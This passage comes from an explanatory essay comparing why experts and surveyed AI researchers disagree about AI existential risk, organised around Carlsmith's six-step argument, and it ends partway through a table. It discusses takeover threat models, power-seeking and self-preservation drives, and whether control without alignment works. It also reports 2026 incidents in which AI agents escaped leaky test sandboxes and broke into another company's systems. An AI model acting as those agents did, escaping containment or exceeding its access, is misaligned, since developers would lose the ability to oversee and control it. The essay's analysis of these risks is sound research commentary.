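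Like the tournament's low forecasters, the skeptics also stressed how hard it would be to kill people in remote places. But the groups were far apart even on a disaster that leaves many survivors. The median skeptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, while the median concerned participant gave 32%, and the difficulty of reaching remote people can't explain most of that difference.

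Finally, they disagreed about how well society would respond. James, a skeptic, compared people to an immune system that reacts when AI does something bad. Riley, on the concerned side, expected regulation to arrive years after the first problems, and thought a company would accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe in return for a much larger chance of getting rich. The skeptics put a 20% chance on people developing powerful AI by 2100 but not using it widely, because of cost, a collective decision or another reason. The concerned group put the chance at 4%. This disagreement is about the step Carlsmith calls Incentives, on which most of his reviewers gave similar estimates.

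James also saw that his or her optimism relied partly on AI safety researchers being worried enough to do the work. If they came to share James's low forecast, it would be harder to defend.

### Many steps to extinction, or many steps to survival

The last explanation is that the groups reason differently about the future in general. Teshi, from the concerned group, thought that skeptics assume survival by default and list everything that would have to happen for humanity to die out. Multiplying the probabilities of those steps gives a low chance of extinction. In Teshi's view, the concerned assume failure by default and list everything that would have to happen for humanity to survive, so the same method gives them a low chance of survival.

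More broadly, the skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments. Three of them named the number of steps to extinction as their main disagreement with the other side. Blake listed predictions that had sounded well reasoned but did not come true, including the population bomb and the Y2K bug, and thought the world was usually too complicated for such theories. The concerned experts were more willing to follow an argument to an unprecedented conclusion.

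One skeptic had also answered Carlsmith's six questions. Multiplied together, the answers gave a probability about a hundredth of the skeptic's direct estimate, which was 0.2%. The skeptic explained that the direct estimate included some hedging, because 2100 is so far away and 0% seems wrong, and then halved it to 0.1%. So even someone who reasons in steps may not fully believe the probability those steps produce.

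A call between Blake and Wesley, a concerned participant, illustrates the disagreement. Blake thought that present safeguards didn't look sufficient and wasn't sure that people would invent better ones in time. Wesley agreed, and couldn't see how anyone who believed this could put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand. Blake thought things could go in countless other ways. Wesley asked why nearly all of those unknown futures should be good.

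This seems to be the strongest challenge to the skeptics' numbers. Doubts about a long argument are a good reason not to accept its conclusion, but they don't by themselves justify being 99.9% sure it is false. To be that sure, the skeptics also need their other premise, that humanity usually survives the dangers it faces. Wesley would accept that premise for most dangers, but not for the arrival of something much smarter than people.

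Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary took up the same dispute. One suggested that the concerned need long arguments because they are predicting a break with history, while the skeptics can just point to the past. Another agreed, but said that this doesn't make such arguments more likely to be right, and that failing to persuade a group of proven forecasters is a strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. That reader also thought AI safety researchers have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right they may be among the most important people in history.

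Nobody yet knows whether this is a general difference in how the two groups think. The concerned experts might be just as suspicious of a long argument about another subject. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest running a similar project on a different topic and checking whether people who trust theoretical arguments make better or worse forecasts.

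## What surveys of AI researchers show about each step

Few participants in the eight-week debate were ordinary machine-learning researchers. Most evidence about that much larger group comes from surveys, which usually cover when powerful AI will arrive or how likely it is to end in disaster. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about objections to the steps in between.

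The objections came from interviews by Vael Gates, who in March 2022 presented the standard arguments for existential risk to around 100 AI researchers and asked for their views. Field transcribed 42 of the interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the objections, and turned the top nine into statements to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field then emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. In this survey, AGI means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

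Field didn't arrange the statements by Carlsmith's steps, but five of them fit a step reasonably well, and a sixth is about the conclusion. The last three columns give each group's average rating.

| Statement | Closest step | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | Timelines | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | Timelines | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
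| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Incentives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | Alignment difficulty | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | Disempowerment | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | The conclusion | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Researchers' views don't always match the steps of the argument exactly. Someone who expects AGI in 2065 accepts Timelines but may still think it too far away to worry about. Future AIs might all be tools because nobody wants to build anything else, which would make Incentives false, or because training reliably produces obedient systems, which would make Alignment difficulty false. A working off switch could also prevent the trillion dollars of damage in High-impact failures.

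No statement in the survey tests Catastrophe directly. In the closest one, 57% agreed that some AIs may have a welfare of their own that people should care about. That is relevant to how valuable a future full of AI could be, but someone can care about AIs' welfare without wanting them in charge.

In Field's survey, safety researchers and academics gave similar answers about self-preservation drives but differed widely on whether people can always turn an AI off. Good Judgment's superforecasters similarly thought alignment would probably be hard but doubted that AI would end up in control. Field's result is weak evidence, though. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

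### Why the percentages can't be multiplied

The percentages in the "agreed" column, such as 51%, are the shares of people who agreed with each statement. They shouldn't be multiplied to estimate the probability that all the statements are true, because somebody who is 60% sure of a statement may tick the same box as somebody who is 99% sure.

The totals also don't show which beliefs go together in the same person. If 51% think self-preservation drives will emerge and 65% don't agree that people can always turn AIs off, the share in both groups could be from 16% to 51%.

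Even the full set of individual answers wouldn't fill in Carlsmith's table, because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A researcher who pictures a chatbot on a company's servers will probably say that people can turn it off, but might answer differently about a system that has been trying to avoid shutdown and has already done a trillion dollars of damage. Field didn't ask about such a system, so the 35% who think people can turn AI off may include some who would give Disempowerment a high probability if they assumed the earlier steps had happened.

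### Tools or agents

Field found that people who expect AIs to be tools without goals also tend to think that the risks are overstated and that humans can just turn AIs off, and tend to want AGI sooner. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. In the opposite view, AI as an uncontrollable agent, self-preservation drives emerge by themselves and researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

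This complicates the attempt to find one step where people disagree. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool has reason to doubt Incentives, Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment all at once, so the three doubts aren't really separate judgements. Some people may also reject each step when asked because they have already decided that the whole story is silly.

But Field's evidence is a network of correlations between pairs of answers, some as low as 0.25. Such correlations would also appear if researchers were spread evenly between the two views, with most somewhere in the middle. 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Holding both views is sensible and doesn't clearly place a researcher in either camp.

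### Do skeptics know the argument less well?

Field also asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety, and found that the least concerned knew them least. In the results, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, and more than that must have come across the term, so the abstract's figure of 21% for those who had heard of it is too low. Still, most respondents didn't know the idea, which is central to Carlsmith's argument.

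Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. This is plausible for some people, but skepticism could just as well cause the unfamiliarity. Someone who hears a summary of the argument and finds it weak has little reason to read the literature. People who find the argument convincing sometimes change careers because of it, and then learn the field's vocabulary.

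People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers). Among those who knew at least fairly well what scalable oversight is (ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than the people checking them), only 15% thought people could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of everyone else. But that group had only 20 to 25 people, so the 15% is three or four of them. None of the seven safety researchers agreed with the statement. If all seven were in the group, a little over 20% of its other members agreed. Some of the apparent effect of knowledge may therefore be a difference between safety researchers and everyone else.

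However, the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts. A skeptic could use Field's reasoning to make an about equally good argument that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Much larger samples come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its most recent published results, from October 2023. AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at any of six leading venues, offered $50 for taking part, and got 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. It ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as coming soon.

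The 2023 answers are out of date, especially on Timelines. Respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took three. Taken together, they gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a higher bar than Carlsmith's APS systems and an earlier date than his 2070, so a typical respondent would probably accept the first step. But when Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the respondents' date was 2116.

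The questions most relevant to Alignment difficulty followed a summary of an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell worries that a very capable AI will give people exactly what they ask for, which may leave out things they care about but forgot to mention. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

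Most of these researchers don't dismiss the alignment problem. They don't necessarily agree with Carlsmith, though, because a problem can be harder than most other problems in AI and still get solved before anyone deploys a dangerous system. Russell's argument is also about badly stated objectives, which a system can have without seeking power.

The respondents were more doubtful about power-seeking itself. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each by 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median below an even chance. By contrast, 82% thought it likely or very likely that AI systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems did something unexpected and arguably gained a little power too, but researchers answering in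 2023 may have imagined something more sinister when asked about attaining power.

### What a 5% chance of extinction means

The most quoted result is that the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction. Grace and colleagues asked about this in four ways. Every respondent got the first question below and one of the other three, chosen at random.

| Question | Median | Mean |
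|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming machines can do every task | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because humans are unable to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The last question is closest to Carlsmith's conclusion, and its median answer of 10% is near his later figure of more than 10%. But respondents estimated these probabilities directly, so their answers don't show which steps they doubt.

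The answers don't fit together very well. Extinction caused by humans losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so the outcome in the last row can't be more probable than the one in the second. But respondents rated it more probable, and the difference in means is too large to be easily explained by chance. This resembles the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge several things together more probable than one of them alone. Naming a cause may make the disaster easier to imagine. The lower mean in the first row is odd too, because assuming very advanced AI should usually raise the risk. That question had respondents divide 100% among good and bad outcomes, which may have made them think harder about the good ones.

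Critics have objected to asking for these numbers at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that questions framed this way promote the idea of extinction. Another worry is that people who already fear AI are more likely to fill in the survey. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts answers that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95% of those who started the survey reached the end. Even if those who dropped out were the least concerned, the median answer would still be 5%.

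Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, AI Impacts found that the median was 5% too. This is good evidence that committed worriers didn't produce the result, though it can't rule out some bias from the 85% who never replied. It also counts against the idea that skepticism comes mostly from ignorance. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates, a much weaker effect than Field's description suggests.

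It is less clear what respondents meant by the 5%. Over half of those who were asked said that concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. AI Impacts admits that respondents may have had disasters other than extinction in mind, and some said in their comments that they did.

### What researchers worry about when nobody suggests an answer

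O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, think the AI Impacts questions treat researchers as if they had special access to the future. They surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024 and asked, as an open question, what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). Overall, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or roughly equalled its risks.

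The two surveys can both be right, because a researcher might see a 5% chance of disaster in some distant decade and still worry most about fake videos at the next election. So if only 3% mention existential risk, the other 97% don't necessarily reject it. Still, people who really believed in a one-in-twenty chance of human extinction would probably mention it more often. Many of the 5% answers may be polite guesses by people who don't want to rule anything out.

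The two teams also disagree about whose sample is better. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their survey, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. The higher figure counts every survey started, and the lower one counts only the responses in the final analysis.

O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is consistent with Field's finding that 27% thought existing paradigms could produce it. Neither result means that respondents reject Timelines, since researchers could still find a new approach by 2070.

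More recent evidence is more limited. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The sample leans towards people who had already worked on or thought about self-improving AI, so the 20 out of 25 figure is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Academics were more skeptical of explosive progress than researchers at the leading companies. This disagreement is relevant to Disempowerment because a sudden jump in AI ability would leave people less time to respond.

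In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions differ too much for the results to show whether opinion changed. Researchers might also want a slowdown because they worry about jobs or misinformation, without accepting any of Carlsmith's later steps.

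### Five minutes of reading and an hour at Harvard

If unfamiliarity causes skepticism, explaining the argument should reduce it. Field tested this by giving each respondent one of four short passages and asking for the same ratings before and after they read it. Three of the passages were Russell's summary of the alignment problem, a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid scenario by Aschenbrenner, one of Carlsmith's reviewers. The fourth, included for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

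Respondents found Russell's passage the most plausible, but no passage clearly changed their views. There was a slight shift towards concern, too small to distinguish from noise. Field takes this to mean that people have robust worldviews they are reluctant to give up. It might equally mean that five minutes was too short or the experiment too small. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Some readers also had specific objections. One said the passage extrapolated naively from a graph, which is an objection to the evidence for Timelines that a better explanation of instrumental convergence would not address.

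A live event seems to have had more effect. In March 2026 Soares, the most worried of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including the idea that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

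*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares answers from 89 people who filled in the same survey before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but most people (54) gave the same answer both times. Another 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them, for an average rise of about 6 percentage points.

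| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. Before the event, their estimates were about as high as everyone else's, so unfamiliarity hadn't made people in this audience skeptical. By the end, the people who knew least tended to give the highest estimates. The two experts who became less worried are too few to show anything, and the other eight had probably heard the arguments before.

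The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate started at around 50%, ten times the AI researchers' figure, so they were not skeptics. There was no comparison group, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard. Kestin and Soares didn't check whether the change lasted. By contrast, the skeptics who argued for eight weeks barely changed their estimates.

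The Harvard question also included the assumption that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so anyone who was skeptical because they expected governments to step in had to set that expectation aside to answer. Such a skeptic could have given a high number both before and after the talk and still put the overall risk at 1%.

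## Comparing the premises experts state in interviews

A probability or a survey rating records what someone believes but not why. Two people with opposite views of AI risk might disagree about what AI can do today, what it will lead to, or whether a future run by AI would be so bad. New evidence could settle a disagreement about what AI can do, but probably not one about what is worth preserving.

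In *Why They Disagree* (2025), Truong, Puranam and Koçak set out to find which kind of disagreement is more common. They used language models to break down what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where interviews often last two or three hours. The results below come from their September 2026 revision, which covers all but two of the first 493 episodes.

### Turning interviews into arguments

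The models first summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. They then split each summary into conclusions and the premises supporting them, including premises that the guest left unstated but the argument needed. They gave every premise one of five labels:

- *Definition:* what a term covers.
- *Present fact:* something is or was the case, such as "no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs".
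- *Forecast:* something will happen, with no explanation of why.
- *Cause:* one thing leads to another, such as "gradual progress gives people time to add safeguards".
- *Value:* something is good or bad.

This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI, of which 209 concerned existential risk. The models classed 106 of those as pessimistic, 87 as optimistic and 16 as neutral.

Next, they paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs in which the same guest had made both. That left 9,182 pairs. The models classified each pair by whether one person could hold both conclusions. They classified 7,526 pairs as incompatible and identified particular premises that clashed in 7,477 of these.

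The last stage separated root disagreements from those that follow from them. If settling one disagreement between two speakers would make another disappear, the second isn't a root. Two speakers can have several root disagreements.

### Mostly causes and forecasts

The table shows what share of root disagreements belong to each type. The last two columns cover two other debates in the same interviews, about AI's effect on jobs and on human relationships.

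| Type of premise | Expected, existential risk | Roots, existential risk | Roots, jobs | Roots, relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 28.6% | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Present fact | 38.6% | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definition | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

"Expected" means the share each type would have if disagreements fell on premises at random. For each pair, Truong and colleagues counted the premises of one type in both arguments and divided by the total number of premises. They then averaged the results over all pairs.

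One pair is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. LeCun's argument has 15 premises and Yampolskiy's has 8. Of these 23 premises, 12 are present facts, 7 are causes, 3 are forecasts and 1 is a definition, so the expected share of forecasts among the roots is 13%. The models found three roots: a forecast, a cause and a present fact. Forecasts therefore make up 33% of the roots, well above the expected share, while present facts make up 52% of the premises but 33% of the roots.

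Present facts are the most common premises, but people mostly cite facts that the other side accepts. For example, LeCun presumably agrees that complex software has bugs. Forecasts will almost certainly exceed their expected share, because nobody can look up the answer. Exceeding the expected share therefore shows fairly little, and the other two debates make a better comparison. Causes make up about the same share of the roots in all three debates, which suggests that disputes about causes are normal when people argue about a new technology.

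Forecasts and causes are also hard to tell apart. Someone who says that superintelligence will arrive gradually usually has a reason, and the label depends on whether they stated that reason. Together the two types make up about two thirds of the roots.

The result for values depends on separating out the root disagreements. Values made up 16.1% of all disagreements about existential risk, almost exactly the expected share, but only 11.1% of the roots, because the models classified many value disagreements as following from something else. That is often plausible. For example, two people may disagree about whether a pause in AI development would be good because they expect different things to happen without one.

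Some of the value disagreements are about what makes good evidence rather than about morals, such as whether anyone can sensibly put a probability on AI doom. The researchers counted these disputes as values when a model's label didn't fit the five types. In another pair, the value in dispute was whether blasphemy is a real harm.

Comparing premises can reveal disputes about values, since it revealed many in the debate about relationships, but it may miss some in the debate about existential risk. A guest explaining why a takeover won't happen doesn't need to say how bad it would be. Most guests also don't say how much delay they would accept to reduce a 1% risk of extinction, even though people who agree on every fact could differ a lot on that.

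### How far to trust the coding

A DeepSeek model and an Anthropic model worked separately at each main stage, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made the final choice. Two doctoral students checked the arguments extracted from 30 summaries. In an earlier round, they had been only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. In June 2026, they accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented.

This is reassuring about extraction, but the students compared the arguments with model-written summaries, not with the interviews, and used the same 30 summaries both times. Their check didn't cover the later stages. When the models decided whether a disagreement about existential risk was a root, the first two both agreed with the final answer in 72.5% of cases, though models can agree with each other and still be wrong.

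Every argument appears in dozens of pairs, so one odd argument can affect the totals many times over. Truong and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly redrawing the set of arguments and recalculating. Causes stayed between about 6 and 17 percentage points above their expected share, and values between about 3 and 8 points below. Redrawing accounts for chance variation among the arguments but not for who the podcast invites.

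Fridman's guests are a strange sample of experts. They include leading AI researchers, but one pair contrasted on existential risk is the film director Alex Garland and the television host Tucker Carlson. Some pessimists worried about dictators using AI, which Carlsmith's argument doesn't cover. Guests also talk to a general audience, so they may leave out their more technical reasons or give reasons that sound good but didn't persuade them.

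The study is also relevant to the complaint that the case for catastrophe needs too many steps. Across all the AI topics, pessimistic arguments had about half a premise more than neutral ones, and optimistic arguments had about 0.2 more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A typical argument had five premises, so the pessimists' arguments were only slightly longer. An argument with more premises also doesn't necessarily have more steps. LeCun used nearly twice as many premises as Yampolskiy, but several were separate reasons for optimism, so one could be wrong without undermining the others.

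### Gradual progress and second chances

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun says that nobody will suddenly discover the secret of superintelligence and switch it on. He expects people to build systems about as smart as a cat, then smarter ones, and to learn to add safeguards along the way. He compares this to the development of jet engines, which became extremely reliable through decades of small improvements, without any general theory of jet safety. He adds that many groups will build AI systems at once, so if one system goes rogue, people can use the others against it ("my smart AI police against your rogue AI").

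In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy compares controlling superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine. He argues that you can recover from a hacked account by getting a new password and credit card, but you get only one chance with an existential risk. The most complex software ever written would therefore have to work the first time and stay free of bugs for a century or more.

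The models identified three sources of disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy: whether AI will improve gradually enough for people to manage it, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether countermeasures will appear as they have for past technologies. The models matched LeCun's claims on the last two with the same opposing premise from Yampolskiy, that there is no second chance, so both come down to whether people could recover from a failure.

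Yampolskiy and LeCun are closer on gradual progress than they appear in the models' summary. Yampolskiy says that systems will "just keep improving" and that people can keep up with the dangers for a while, but not indefinitely, because the gap in ability eventually gets too big. Someone could accept LeCun's forecast and still agree with Yampolskiy about the eventual outcome, so this may not count as a disagreement under the study's test.

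They also agree that nobody can prove an advanced AI system safe. LeCun expects some safeguards to fail and need fixing, but he calls it ridiculous to think that getting one slightly wrong would kill everyone. Their most important disagreement seems to be about whether people will survive mistakes with AI long enough to learn from them.

The total risk depends heavily on whether the danger falls over time. Suppose advanced AI carries a 1% chance of a fatal failure each year. If that chance stays the same, the probability of at least one such failure within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If people learn enough to halve the yearly chance every five years, the total is about 10%. LeCun's example of jet engines is a case of falling danger. Yampolskiy expects the danger from AI to grow, because the systems keep getting more capable while people don't.

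One weakness of the comparison with jets is that a crash kills only the people on one plane and leaves wreckage engineers can study. But Yampolskiy also says that the damage a system can do is proportional to its abilities, which implies that early failures will be small and give people some of the practice LeCun is counting on. Yampolskiy answers that this practice hasn't worked so far, since people have found ways to make every large language model do things its developers didn't intend.

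### Where these arguments meet the six steps

LeCun can accept both Timelines and Incentives. He said in 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more, which still allows for it well before 2070. His views also fit with Incentives, because he wants to build AI that plans and pursues objectives.

LeCun's disagreement with Carlsmith starts at the Alignment difficulty premise. LeCun argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Orangutans, he says, are nearly as smart as people, but they aren't a social species and have no such desire. He also argues that people have every reason to build AI that obeys them. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence makes a creature power-hungry, but instrumental convergence doesn't depend on such a desire, and it applies to the kind of planning systems LeCun favours. His better reply is that the systems'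 objectives can include safeguards, such as an instruction to obey people. Carlsmith and Garfinkel were arguing about whether developers can make such safeguards keep working in new situations.

LeCun's AI police would help prevent High-impact failures and Disempowerment, but Carlsmith's reply to Aschenbrenner applies here too. If nobody has solved alignment, there may be no reliable AI police. LeCun's confidence about these later steps therefore depends partly on his confidence about Alignment difficulty.

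Yampolskiy's position differs from Carlsmith's mainly in its time frame. Fridman introduces Yampolskiy as more than 99.99% sure that AGI will eventually destroy civilisation, so a disaster in 2120 would fit his forecast but fall outside the period Carlsmith's covers.

Truong and colleagues also sorted the guests' arguments about existential risk into five broader questions. These questions don't follow Carlsmith's steps, so the second column is only a rough match.

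| Question | Closest step | Optimists' arguments | Pessimists' arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly can decisive AI capability emerge? | Timelines, Disempowerment | 21 | 35 |
| Can people engineer AI's motives and keep control? | Alignment difficulty, Disempowerment | 29 | 35 |
| Is the danger human misuse, or AI acting on its own? | Incentives | 12 | 16 |
| Is AI humanity's protector or its successor? | Catastrophe | 20 | 16 |
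| Is precaution premature or overdue? | None | 19 | 13 |

Experts made the most arguments about speed and control. Speed here covers both how suddenly AI's abilities grow and when APS systems arrive, so a person could be certain of Timelines and still disagree with Yampolskiy about speed.

Experts' values mattered mostly on the question about protectors and successors, as superforecasters' values did when they judged the Catastrophe step. Four guests argued that machines could carry life from Earth to other planets even if biological humans died out. One argument was that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by disease, because the AI might go on to do something interesting. Most optimists did not reach this question because they expected people to stay in control.

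Some of the other optimistic arguments don't contradict Carlsmith. Six interviewees said AI could protect humanity from dangers such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. That is a reason to build AI even at some risk, but it doesn't make any of his six premises less likely.

LeCun's views have changed little since 2024. He remains unworried, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). In Seoul in October 2026, he again pointed to gradual progress and the example of jets, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He also said that developers can tune language models to avoid dangerous answers, though in 2024 he had said that language models weren't controllable and rested his hopes on a different design.

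He blames the recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). Better isolation is like the repair an engineer would make after a fault in a jet engine, and people did survive these failures and respond to them. But the leaks don't explain why the agents used them, so patching the sandbox would make the next escape harder without making the agents less inclined to try.

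## The authors of "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

LeCun and Yampolskiy gave separate interviews, and other people worked out where they disagreed. The "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" teams, whose views are just as far apart, have worked out for themselves where they disagree.

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a California research group, published *AI 2027*. It presents a scenario in which AI overtakes people at almost everything within about two years. Kokotajlo and Lifland had been two of Carlsmith's three most worried reviewers. Two weeks later, by coincidence, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay comparing AI with electricity and the internet. That November, members of both groups published a list of what they agreed on.

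### From automated research to takeover

The argument behind *AI 2027* has four steps:

1. AI companies automate coding, and then AI research as a whole.
2. The automated researchers build better automated researchers, a loop called recursive self-improvement. Within about a year this produces superintelligence, AI far better than people at virtually everything.
3. The developers fail to give these systems the goals they intended, and a race with China discourages them from slowing down.
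4. The systems take control, because by then nobody can stop them.

The race in "AI 2027" involves corporate espionage and a build-up of weapons, and readers can choose how the story continues, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025). *On different worldviews*, which compares "AI 2027" with "AI as Normal Technology", recounts that humanity dies out within a few years in the bleaker version.

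The speed of the second step affects nearly everything after it. If that step is fast, Carlsmith's Timelines premise is true with decades to spare, researchers have months instead of years to solve alignment, and governments have little time to learn from a small accident before a large one.

### Why capability might not become power

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to have profound effects, but they expect those effects to come gradually. They object to putting probabilities on AI catastrophe, so they offer no estimates to compare with Carlsmith's.

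Narayanan and Kapoor start their argument by separating invention from adoption. In Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides, a language model is a new method, an AI code editor is a product that uses it, and people making simple apps with AI are early adopters. The last stage is adaptation, when organisations and laws change. They argue that better AI speeds up the first stage but does little to speed up the last. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks.

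"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so there are many chances to intervene. It also argues that the main limits on what AI can do are outside the system, such as regulation and the need for real-world data, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. It concludes that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

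The claim about deployment looks like the weakest part of *AI as Normal Technology*. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in 2026 were still in testing. *AI 2027* also places much of the danger inside an AI company, before the public gets the strongest systems. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would do little to contain a system that its developer already runs on its own computers. The break-in makes control look harder than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested, because isolating a system during tests is one of the most basic ways to control it.

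In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project rejects six claims from *AI as Normal Technology*, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, that control without alignment is enough, and that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible. On the last point, Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, argued that evolution never selected people for making the best possible forecasts, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of forecasting ability.

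Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability isn't fixed by biology, because it includes the use of tools, and AI is one of those tools. They think there are few real-world tasks on which AI could far outperform people, as it does in chess. This is a good reply for tasks like election forecasting, where a team can use AI. It is less reassuring about Disempowerment, where people are trying to control the tool itself.

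The two sides also interpret the same facts about adoption differently. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors were using AI, which suggests fast adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this includes transcribing dictated notes, and that the share asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Those figures are old, but they show why counting users isn't enough to determine how much responsibility people have handed to AI.

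### Eleven points of agreement

The joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared on the blog of Asterisk magazine. It grew out of a workshop in July 2025 at which people from both sides spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen then revised it with Narayanan and Kapoor.

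They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Their points don't follow the structure of Carlsmith's argument, so the last column matches them to it only roughly.

| What both sides accept | What they still dispute | Closest step |
|---|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology, and automating part of research moves the bottleneck elsewhere | Whether this stops being true shortly before strong AGI | Timelines |
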